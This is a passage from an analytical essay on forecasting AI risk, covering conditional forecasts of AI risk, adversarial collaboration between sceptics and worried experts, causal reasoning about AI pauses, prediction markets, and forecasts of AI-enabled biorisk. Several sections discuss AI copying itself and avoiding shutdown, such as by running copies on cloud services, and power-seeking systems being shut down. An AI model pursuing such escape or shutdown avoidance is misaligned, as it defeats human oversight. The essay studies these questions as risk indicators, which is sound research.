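The groups even disagreed about whether some evidence should raise or lower their estimates. Experts would raise theirs by half if no capable and aligned AI system existed by 2070, presumably because they expect capable systems to exist by then. Superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that nobody had built AGI. If so, both groups would learn more from two separate questions, one about whether AGI exists and one about whether it is aligned.

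Whether a disaster raises or lowers an estimate can also depend on the kind of disaster. Experts said that the lockout would nearly double their estimate. A reader found this surprising, since a frightening incident might also push governments to act. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that in its other study, participants worried about AI had said that escalating incidents with many deaths or great damage would lower their estimates for that reason. The two groups of worried participants overlapped substantially, so the difference may come from the wording, or from only five experts answering about the lockout. How anyone should use such an event depends heavily on whether it causes a change in risk or only signals one.

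### Eight weeks of argument between worried experts and sceptics

That other study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 and published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It recruited 11 AI experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read background material, debated online and by video, and looked for questions whose answers, mostly due by 2030, would change their estimates. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on this, and the worried experts spent a median of 31.

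Participants estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100, which included extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement. Some of the movement had little to do with the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the greater attention politicians and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

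This result isn't unusual for the method. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that only about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said beliefs had changed. Another 24% said beliefs had not changed, and about 41% said it was complicated.

For each pair of a worried participant and a sceptic, the Institute calculated how much learning the answer to a question was expected to reduce their disagreement. The best question for both sides was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself autonomously and avoid being shut down. The median pair's estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart, and the answer was expected to narrow that gap by about 5%, to 21.48 points.

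The Forecasting Research Institute gives an example of a fairly informative question for each side. A worried participant who puts the risk at 25% sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower their estimate to 6.2%. If the event didn't happen, their estimate would rise to 29.7%. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% sees a 20% chance of an event that would raise their estimate to 3.37%, and would drop to 0.41% without it. In both cases, the average of the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, equals the current estimate.

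Now suppose it is the same event. If it happens, the two people end up less than 3 points apart, which seems to resolve their dispute. If it doesn't, they end up more than 29 points apart. The expected gap is 0.2 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 29.3 = 24 points, the same as before. Each person's possible future estimates average out to their current one, so learning whether the event happens can shrink the expected gap only if they disagree about how likely it is, or if the answer might reverse which of them is more worried. People who still disagree after months of discussion may have few questions left that meet either condition.

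### Why different evidence moves each group

The METR question mattered to the two sides for opposite reasons. Sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments about dangerous AI but would respond to a real demonstration. The worried group already expected AI to develop dangerous abilities, and would be reassured if years of further progress did not produce them. Apart from this question, sceptics tended to care most about new lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking by AI, while worried participants tended to care most about progress in alignment. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability get a lot of public attention, but neither group ranked them highly.

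*Conditional Trees* found a similar pattern, but it was hardly an independent check, because its eight superforecasters had all taken part in the adversarial collaboration and the Institute drew its experts from that project's candidate list. Since nearly all the sceptics were superforecasters and all the worried participants were AI experts, we can't tell from either study whether the difference comes from their views about AI or from their training and habits as forecasters.

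Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. They disagreed about what would follow. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics also thought it would be harder for AI to kill everyone, and were more confident in society's response. A test in 2029 might show that AI can copy itself, but not how long AI would then take to displace people or whether anyone would stop it.

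Over a thousand years, the two groups' estimates are much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people with very low well-being. The gap narrows partly because this estimate counts more kinds of harm, but also because the worried group put most of the risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly across the millennium. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous is therefore about when the harm would happen.

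One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The Institute thinks this is mostly because trusted colleagues changing their minds would suggest they had seen important new evidence. If so, the question mainly shows that participants expected such evidence but couldn't say what it would be.

### Waiting for answers

As of October 2026, the 2030 deadlines are more than three years away. A qualifying event could settle one of these questions earlier, but no one can establish that an event didn't happen until the deadline passes. On the question about AI copying itself, the event not happening was the result that would have reassured the worried group.

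Unclear wording could also lead to disputes about whether something counts. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that "avoiding being deactivated" might mean running spare copies on several commercial cloud services or secretly taking over well-protected computing centres, which the reader thought was much harder. If a system could do only the first, two honest judges might give opposite answers to the study's best question. The question about power-seeking has a different problem, which is that it is narrow. An incident counts only if developers try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost more than $5 million, so a serious incident involving a cheaper system would be excluded.

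Five of the 75 interview questions have an earlier date, 2026 or 2027. One is partly about whether journals have published three review articles written entirely by AI. None of the five was in the final set that forecasters scored, so their answers will help little in checking the scores. Two are listed under 2027, but their rules give 2030 as the deadline, and someone would have to correct this discrepancy before declaring an answer.

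Every score in the study depends on a participant's forecast of how they would react to news, and people may react differently when the news arrives. An expert who says that a safe decade would halve their estimate might, after that decade, find reasons to think the danger is still ahead. A better test will be possible in 2030, when the answers are known. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking participants for new estimates then and comparing them with what they had predicted.

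The method has also spread beyond the original group. In Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), anyone can forecast four of the best questions and the risk of extinction given each one, which could eventually provide a much larger sample. The Institute has tried conditional trees on baseball games, where answers come quickly. Baseball can show whether people's conditional forecasts are coherent and how accurate they are, but not which events matter for AI. The Institute's pilot survey with METR in 2025 and forecasts of human-caused epidemics also use conditional questions.

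### Disagreements that no indicator would settle

Even perfect indicators would not settle some disputes about AI risk. In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first released in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong examined the reasons guests on the Lex Fridman podcast gave for their views about AI. They used several language models to break each argument into premises, including unstated ones, and to find where optimists and pessimists contradicted each other.

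On existential risk, they compared more than 9,000 pairs of opposing arguments and judged that the conclusions conflicted in 82% of pairs. They then looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two sides resolved everything else. On average, 40% of these were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values, which leaves about 4% for definitions. Facts made up 39% of the premises, so the speakers cited facts much more often than they disagreed about them.

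By this count, about 15% of the root disagreements concern values or definitions, where no event could prove either side right. Koçak and colleagues think time can narrow disputes about forecasts and research can narrow disputes about causes, which seems too hopeful for existential risk. In their example of a causal dispute, AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks many well-behaved AI systems could keep a bad one in check, while computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks humanity would get no second chance. Smaller accidents can provide some evidence, but a direct test would require the catastrophe to happen.

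Yampolskiy argues that nobody can guarantee safety permanently, while LeCun argues that the risks are manageable. Ten safe years would support LeCun's position but barely weaken Yampolskiy's, because Yampolskiy applies a much stricter standard of safety. The two would have to agree on what level of safety they are arguing about before choosing an indicator.

The percentages are rough. Podcast guests are a poor sample of informed opinion, and language models identified the conflicting premises and classified each one. Two human reviewers checked whether the models had extracted 200 of the arguments faithfully and had no reservations about 196, but this check didn't cover whether the models had correctly identified the source of each disagreement. Speakers may also have reasons they don't give on a podcast.

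People who disagree about the size of a risk may still be able to agree on what to do about it. In the adversarial collaboration, several sceptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high. One said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, since both are far too high.

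## When a condition causes the risk and when it only signals it

A conditional forecast describes what somebody should believe after learning that an event has happened. A government choosing a policy needs to know what would follow if it made the event happen. Learning of an event can raise the estimated risk even when causing it would lower the risk, or the reverse. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation that distinguishes observing an event from causing it. P(C|X) is the probability of a catastrophe C given that an observer sees event X, while P(C|do(X)) is the probability of C if somebody brings X about. A policy that brings X about reduces the risk only if P(C|do(X)) is lower than P(C|do(not X)), the probability of C if somebody prevents X.

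### Why a helpful pause can look harmful

In this invented example, governments sometimes order a pause in training the most powerful AI models. There is a 20% chance of a serious warning incident. Governments order a pause 80% of the time if the incident occurs and 5% of the time if it doesn't. The table shows what happens in 10,000 worlds.

| What happens | Worlds | Risk in each world | Expected catastrophes |
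| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident, pause | 1,600 | 30% | 480 |
| Incident, no pause | 400 | 50% | 200 |
| No incident, pause | 400 | 4% | 16 |
| No incident, no pause | 7,600 | 8% | 608 |

A pause lowers the risk of catastrophe whether or not there has been an incident. But to an observer who sees only pauses and catastrophes, pauses seem to make catastrophe about two and a half times as likely, because it occurs in 496 of the 2,000 worlds with a pause (24.8%) and 808 of the 8,000 without one (10.1%). This comparison is misleading because an incident occurred in 80% of the worlds with a pause but in only 5% of the others.

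Now suppose governments impose a pause in every world. Incidents remain as common as before, so the risk is:

P(C|do(pause)) = 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 4% = 9.2%

If governments never pause, it is:

P(C|do(no pause)) = 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 8% = 16.4%

Imposing a pause therefore cuts the risk by 7.2 percentage points. Confounding distorts the first comparison. It arises when a common cause, here the incident, affects both the condition and the harm.

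The same method can evaluate more complicated policies, such as pausing after every incident and never otherwise. That policy would reduce the overall risk only slightly, from 13.0% under governments' existing habits to 12.4%. Most of the benefit of a universal pause comes from the much more common worlds where no incident has occurred yet.

### What the arrows in a network mean

A Bayesian network for this example has an arrow from the incident to the pause, and arrows from both to the catastrophe. If the arrows are causal, each one means that changing the first variable could change the probability of the second. To calculate the effect of imposing a pause, an analyst deletes the arrow from the incident to the pause, because an imposed pause doesn't depend on whether an incident occurs, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

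Probabilities alone can't show which way an arrow should point. Suppose an analyst reverses the first arrow, so that pauses cause incidents, perhaps by driving research into secret laboratories. If a pause has a 20% chance, and incidents follow 80% of pauses and occur 5% of the time otherwise, this network reproduces every number in the table. But in this network, imposing a pause would raise the chance of an incident to 80% and the risk of catastrophe to 24.8%. The two networks therefore fit the same records but imply opposite policies. Here the dates would rule out the reversed arrow, since the incident came before the pause.

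Drawing the network at least exposes such assumptions to criticism. A missing arrow is also an assumption, so a critic can ask why the network shows no other common cause of the pause and the catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues value Bayesian networks for making causal structure explicit, such as how the later stages of a cyberattack depend on the earlier ones. They warn that large networks are hard to compute and that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated probabilities. A variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of causes.

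Some networks of conditional probabilities are not causal. In McCaslin and colleagues' conditional trees, an arrow may mean only that one event is evidence about another.

### Adjusting for the common cause

The calculation of 9.2% is an example of adjustment. The analyst estimates the risk with a pause separately for worlds with and without an incident, then weights the results by how common incidents are overall:

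P(C|do(X)) = Σ P(C|X, i)P(i)

The observed risk uses the same conditional risks but weights them by how common incidents are among worlds with a pause:

P(C|X) = Σ P(C|X, i)P(i|X)

Adjusting for incidents works only if the analyst knows whether one occurred in each case and has cases with and without a pause, both after an incident and when there was none. If governments always paused after an incident, the analyst would have no data on how dangerous it is to continue after one. The analyst must also avoid adjusting for the pause's own effects. If a pause reduces risk by giving developers time to repair a flaw, an analyst who compares only cases where the flaw remains will miss that benefit.

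Partial adjustment may not be enough to correct the comparison. Suppose half of all incidents are secret, and governments respond to them as they do to public ones. An analyst who adjusts only for the public incidents will estimate the risk at 22.2% with a pause and 13.2% without one. This is closer to the truth than the raw comparison, but it still makes pauses look harmful.

If nobody outside government knows about any of the incidents, more data on pauses and catastrophes won't show whether pauses cause the risk to rise. The records would look the same in a world without incidents where pauses themselves raised the risk from 10.1% to 24.8%. An analyst would need other evidence to choose between these explanations, or would have to assume one of them.

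There are no records of AI catastrophes, so risk estimates have to come from judgment. To get a causal estimate for an AI pause, a survey can specify that governments impose the pause regardless of what has happened. If it asks only about the risk "if there is a pause", some experts will imagine that frightening events led to it, and others will imagine a calm decision to be careful.

### Whether markets can guide decisions

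A conditional prediction market lets people bet on an outcome under a stated condition. For example, a contract might pay $1 if an AI catastrophe occurs by 2050, with refunds for everyone if governments don't order a pause by 2030. A price of 25 cents would suggest that traders put the risk given a pause at 25%. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a system of government called futarchy, which would compare the prices for adopting and rejecting a policy and choose the option with the better predicted outcome.

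In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight objects that these prices measure correlation. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. A trader who thinks vitamin D does nothing should still bet that people with high levels will live longer. Similarly, a trader who knows that pauses help would pay about 25 cents for a catastrophe contract conditional on a pause and 10 cents for one conditional on no pause. Dynomight made the same point in 2022 in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, as did *Prediction Markets are Confounded* in 2015.

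Hanson accepts that the two can differ, but argues in *Decision Selection Bias* that this happens only when the decision depends on information that the prices don't reflect. He thinks careful design can prevent it, and recommends letting insiders trade, announcing when the decision will be made, and reading the prices just before then. In the pause example, traders would then know whether an incident had occurred. They would compare 30% with 50%, or 4% with 8%, and either comparison favours a pause. But officials would have to reveal what they know or trade on it, which is a lot to ask if they have secret reports about AI systems.

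Dynomight also showed that letting the prices determine the decision doesn't remove the problem by itself. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The coin with the higher price gets flipped, and its contracts pay $1 if it lands heads. Coin A is the better choice, but if traders expect to learn which way B always lands before the market closes, they should pay more for B, because if it always lands tails, its price will collapse, it won't be flipped, and they will get a refund.

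Bolton Bailey tried this with real traders and revealed coin B's nature 24 hours before the market closed. Before the reveal, they bid B well above A, as Dynomight had predicted, but the final prices were right. Hanson replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the bias arises only if traders set a price, then information arrives, and then somebody decides.

In Dynomight's harder version, the market is as likely each day to close as to reveal B's nature. A fair price for B is then about 74 cents, and if the market closes before the reveal, it picks the worse coin. Hanson proposes holding a separate market before each possible decision, with "wait" as an option. That would be workable for a yearly policy review, but harder for a pause that governments might order at any time.

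*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the bias would survive even if the market controlled the decision. It imagines a proposal to build a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square. If traders believe the market would approve the bull only in good times, they will expect prosperity if it is approved, and their bets will help get it approved. A useful bailout could fail because its approval would suggest that a crisis is coming. A market might reject a helpful AI pause for the same reason.

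This bias requires traders to have private information that the price doesn't yet reflect when the decision is made. The essay concedes that the bias shrinks when everyone is well informed, but a market is also less useful in that case. Its real-world evidence is weak. Traders at Ford in the mid-2000s overpriced unpromising car features, perhaps because they assumed that Ford would test only features with hidden merit. But the data included features that Ford never showed to customers, and may have counted refunded contracts as worthless, which would also make the prices look too high.

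### The price of deciding at random

Making the decision at random removes the confounding, because a coin flip is unrelated to incidents. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. If it lands on 20, the decision is made by coin flip and the bets count. Otherwise, everyone gets a refund and the decision-maker can use the prices freely. In the pause example, traders should then price catastrophe at 9.2 cents with a pause and 16.4 cents without one.

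The refunds are essential, because if a coin flip settled 5% of decisions but every bet counted, the prices would be about 23 cents and 10 cents, and pauses would still look harmful. Hanson suggests a less demanding scheme, randomly rejecting 5% of the changes the market would have approved. He says this should give good estimates for rejecting a proposal, but may leave the estimates for adopting one biased.

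Some randomness in the decision may be unavoidable. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that always choosing the option with the best forecast doesn't reliably reward honest forecasting, whatever scoring rule the market uses. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) cites a theorem by Chen and colleagues that honesty is the only best strategy in such a market if and only if every option has some chance of being chosen. It also describes an exception, in which people report at the same time without seeing one another's forecasts. Otherwise, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out, the decision-maker must sometimes choose an option that looks worse.

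For AI, deciding at random could mean carrying on after an alarming incident because of a die roll. In the invented example, flipping a coin 5% of the time adds 0.18 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, compared with always pausing. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes making random decisions only 0.1% of the time, which cuts the added risk to 0.0036 points but leaves traders little reason to do research. To offer the same expected reward as a $10,000 subsidy, the organiser would have to put up $10 million, which would be returned 99.9% of the time. An insurer could cover this for slightly more than $10,000, or traders could use the same money in 1,000 markets at once. Critics in the comments doubt that tying up so much money would be that cheap.

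Manipulation is also cheaper when bets rarely settle. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes a hypothetical case in which bets settle 1% of the time and officials otherwise follow the higher price in 80% of cases. A contractor could then afford to risk about 160 times the value of a government contract to inflate its own price. An AI company that wanted to avoid a pause would have a similar incentive. Supporters of random decisions reply that larger subsidies would attract traders to bet against the manipulator.

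All these schemes need the decision-maker's cooperation. A forecasting website can't make governments decide on a pause by rolling a die.

### Reading a live question about AI

Manifold, a forecasting website that uses play money, runs a conditional market based on the Forecasting Research Institute's questions. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* asks whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. In May 2026 it had these prices:

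| Condition | Risk if it holds | Risk if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response to an AI catastrophe before 2050 is insufficient (both figures assume the catastrophe) | 66% | 4% |
| AI system shut down for seeking power, by 2050 | 45% | 13% |
| AI blocks many people from money, voting or other basics, by 2030 | 34% | 8% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years, 2023–2030 | 13% | 5% |

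A shutdown is evidence that a system sought power, which is a reason for alarm even if shutting it down helps. The second row therefore doesn't show that developers should leave power-seeking systems running. The 13% also combines worlds where no system seeks power with worlds where one does and nobody stops it. It would be more useful to ask first whether a system seeks power, and then compare the risk if developers are made to shut it down with the risk if they are prevented from doing so.

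These prices deserve little trust anyway, since apparently only two people had traded. Except in the first row, which leaves out worlds without an AI catastrophe before 2050, the overall risk must lie between the two figures. The shutdown row therefore puts it at 13% or more and the revenue row at 13% or less, so they agree only if a shutdown is certain not to happen and revenue is certain to keep doubling. But Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting power-seeking behavior?* put the chance of a shutdown at 66% in May 2025, and Metaculus' version had put it at 70% in October 2024, with 12 forecasters. With a 66% chance of a shutdown, the shutdown row implies an overall risk of 34%. On Metaculus, lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (2024) stood at 2% in October 2025, with 76 forecasters. More traders might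 remove these contradictions, but they couldn't collect their winnings after the catastrophe, and the prices would still not show what a shutdown causes.

### Warnings that cause nothing

Ignoring an indicator because it doesn't cause the harm is the opposite mistake. In the pause example, an observer who can't see incidents should raise their estimate from 13.0% to 24.8% when governments announce a pause, but that increase isn't a reason to oppose the pause. Someone who already knew about the incident should lower their estimate from 34% to 30% on hearing the same announcement.

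Measures of how informative a question is can leave out causation. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) uses mutual information, which is essentially the same as the value of information. The score is the same whether the indicator causes the harm, the harm causes the indicator, or something else causes both. The score is therefore suitable for choosing what to monitor, but not for choosing what to change.

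A warning sign is useful only while it remains linked to the risk. If governments started pausing every year as a routine precaution, a pause would no longer be evidence of an incident, and an observer who saw a pause should put the risk at 9.2%. Similarly, a fall in reported AI incidents is reassuring only if companies are still reporting them.

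## How AI capabilities and safeguards change the risk of a human-caused epidemic

Human-caused epidemics are a rare case in which researchers can see what happens to a conditional forecast of AI risk after its condition comes true. In a 2025 study, experts estimated how much various advances in AI would raise the risk of such an epidemic. At least one of those advances had already happened before the study came out, and another group of forecasters later estimated almost the same risk.

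### How much experts thought AI would add

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute. Both groups estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. Respondents then considered 13 scenarios in which language models had reached a particular level of ability by early 2026.

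One scenario used the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to fix problems in virology experiments. The median expert estimated that if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on this test, the risk would be 1.5%, five times the baseline. The baseline includes the AI progress each expert already expected. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that some other abilities raised the estimate by a similar amount and that superforecasters gave similar answers.

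The fivefold increase understates the risk ratio because the 0.3% baseline already includes the chance that AI reaches this level. Suppose an expert gave AI a 10% chance of reaching it by early 2026. Since 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.17% ≈ 0.3%, the expert would put the risk at about 0.17% if AI fell short, for a risk ratio of about 9. The expert could not consistently give AI more than a 20% chance, because 0.2 × 1.5% already equals the full 0.3%.

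The medians don't show how much the experts disagreed. The Institute's charts include a 95% confidence interval around each median, but this measures how precisely the survey estimates the median, not how far apart the experts' answers were. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives the spread for a later survey of 77 forecasters, who answered a very similar question about 2028. Their median was also 0.3%, but the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

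### A condition that came true years early

The median respondent in the 2025 study expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030. The Institute then tested current models with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level by April 2025. AI had probably also met a second condition by giving strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats.

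TIME's *In the Loop* (2025) reported that human-caused pandemics could now be five times more likely than a year earlier. That estimate follows from the experts' answers if the experts stood by them, but they answered before they knew about o3.

A forecaster who is wrong about when something will happen can still be right about its consequences, but this is harder to believe when the error is five years or more. Someone who expected AI to match top virologists in 2032 may have been picturing a system far more capable than o3 in every other way. If so, the 1.5% is an estimate of the risk from that imagined system rather than from o3, even though o3 met the condition.

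### What novices could do in a laboratory

Critics had already questioned whether written tests reveal much about biological risk. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the existing studies and found them to be at an early stage and often speculative. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* said that such tests arguably miss important physical obstacles. It suggested using real laboratory work to measure human uplift, which is how much access to an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a task. Most of the virologists interviewed for *Virologist Opinions* also wanted laboratory data before they would accept that an AI model could design a new pathogen.

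*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that modelled parts of the work of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. To measure what the models could do without protection, the researchers used versions whose safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, were switched off.

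Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small, but nine successes are too few to rule out a large effect. The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. Because success was much rarer than that, their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

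However, people who had language models did better on four of the five tasks and got further through the intermediate steps. In an analysis they devised after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They concluded that the benefit was probably modest.

Language models help novices much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those without. Models probably help less in the laboratory partly because novices there can't tell when the advice is wrong. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and participants who used the models more did no better on the only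 task with enough successes to check.

The advice was also often bad. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the conversations and notebooks for one of the tasks. The original analysis had counted 56 people with language models as having requested the right materials, but only 29 used a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan may have been more able to begin with, but it suggests that poor lab technique was not the only obstacle.

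Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions, so a new trial could find more uplift, but none appears to have been published for these models. The existing trial also left out some difficulties a real attacker would face, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. It is therefore a poor guide to what current models add and to how many people could carry out the whole process.

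### How forecasters reacted to the trial

Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they came out. Nearly every group expected far more success than the results showed.

| Success at all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
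| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |

Biosecurity experts came between the other two groups. The virologists knew the most about the work and made the worst predictions, perhaps because experts forget how hard their skills were to learn. But there were only 17 virologists, so the differences between groups could be due to chance.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 learned the results and estimated the risk of an epidemic again. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The forecasters had expected language models to more than double the success rate, and although the trial showed no measurable benefit, most changed their view of the overall risk little or not at all.

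That is reasonable if laboratory skill is only one of several things stopping an attack. Forecasters' answers about a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models fit this explanation. If 25% of people with language models succeeded and only 5% of those without, the median forecaster would put the risk at 0.7%, up from 0.3%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would slightly more than double the estimated risk of an epidemic. If half the participants succeeded, the estimate would be 1.3%.

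They didn't expect either result soon. The median forecast for people with language models was 7% in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial. Those forecasts could be too low, since the 2025 study's participants badly underestimated how quickly AI would do well on the virology test.

### Why the estimate did not rise to 1.5%

The survey of 77 forecasters took place after the Institute announced that o3 met the virology condition. If the forecasters had agreed with the experts in the earlier study, their first median should have been close to 1.5%, but it was 0.3%, the same as the earlier baseline.

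The two surveys asked different people, and people disagree greatly about this risk, but chance differences between the samples are unlikely to explain the whole gap. At least three-quarters of the later respondents said 1% or less, so the earlier experts' 1.5% would have been in the top quarter of the later answers. The larger share of superforecasters in the later survey also explains little of the gap, because superforecasters and experts had given similar answers in 2025.

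The surveys defined the harm differently, which makes the gap harder to explain. The later survey counted an outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage, and it included accidents as well as attacks. Adding the damage threshold as an alternative can only make the event more likely, so respondents should have given higher estimates.

A better explanation is that the virology test was a weak indicator. A model that does well on it can answer hard questions, but that doesn't show that a novice can use the answers. The trial later gave this view some support, because o3 was among the models that participants could use. But the 77 forecasters made their first estimate of 0.3% before they saw the trial's results, so the trial can't explain why it was so low. They may have already discounted the test, or assumed that developers' safeguards would block much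 of the help.

The conditional estimates may also have been unstable. In another part of the 2025 study, experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. That was lower than the 1.5% estimated if a model did well on a written test, even though the first condition should be far more dangerous. Experts may have interpreted the two questions differently, but they may also have raised their estimate to a little over 1% in response to any alarming advance.

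The later survey has a similar oddity. Before seeing the trial's results, the median forecaster expected 27% of people with language models to succeed, and put the risk at 0.3%. But when asked to suppose that 25% would succeed in a later trial, the median forecaster put the risk at 0.7%. Part of this difference makes sense, because a jump from 5% to 25% in a year would suggest fast progress. The median forecaster may also be a different person on each question. Even so, forecasters seem to give higher risk estimates when asked to suppose a result than when they already expect a similar one.

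The weak test and the unstable estimates are probably the main reasons for the gap, and both make it unwise to treat 1.5% as the current risk. They don't show that 0.3% is right, since forecasters had no record of epidemics caused with AI's help to base that figure on either. The most direct check would be to tell the original 68 respondents that AI has met the condition and ask them to estimate the risk again.

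### A model with six variables

Asking experts for a single conditional probability leaves out how an advance in AI would lead to an epidemic. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, breaks the process into six variables. It covers only individuals or very small groups who deliberately cause an epidemic, and leaves out accidents, attacks by states and weapons that don't spread from person to person. The variables are:

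- A, the number of people of a given type
- L, the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
- O, the share of those who would get past police and other defences
- R, the share who would try in a given year
- E, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- D, the number of deaths if it does

For each type of person, the chance of an epidemic in a year is approximately A × L × O × R × E. Adding these chances across all types gives the total risk, and multiplying that total by D gives the expected deaths.

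Righetti compares the present with a world in which AI has crossed two thresholds. In that world, AI teaches laboratory skills well enough that another 10% of science and engineering graduates could make a virus as complex as influenza, and it helps produce attack plans that an expert panel would judge satisfactory. The table uses Righetti's central estimates, with O at about 67% for people with biology doctorates and 33% for everyone else, and E at 20% throughout. The last column is a rough calculation from those estimates.

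| Type of person | Number | Could make a virus, now → with AI | Would try each year, per million, now → with AI | Yearly risk of an epidemic, now → with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory biology PhDs | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.12% → 0.24% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.04% → 0.87% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.01% → 0.26% |

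Today, the small group of trained biologists accounts for about 70% of the risk in this calculation. With AI, graduates in other fields account for more than 60%, because there are so many of them and AI adds so much to their abilities. Most of the increase therefore depends on whether AI can teach people who start with little skill, which the novice trial was meant to measure.

This rough calculation assumes that O is the share of people who get through. Righetti's published table describes O as the share who would be "caught or stopped", but its totals fit much better under this reading. The calculation gives a total of 0.17% now and 1.4% with AI. Righetti's own simulations, which vary all the inputs, give 0.15% and about 1.0%.

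| Estimate, with 90% range | Now | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Righetti, yearly risk | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Median of 11 reviewers, yearly risk | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Righetti, expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Median of 11 reviewers, expected deaths a year | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

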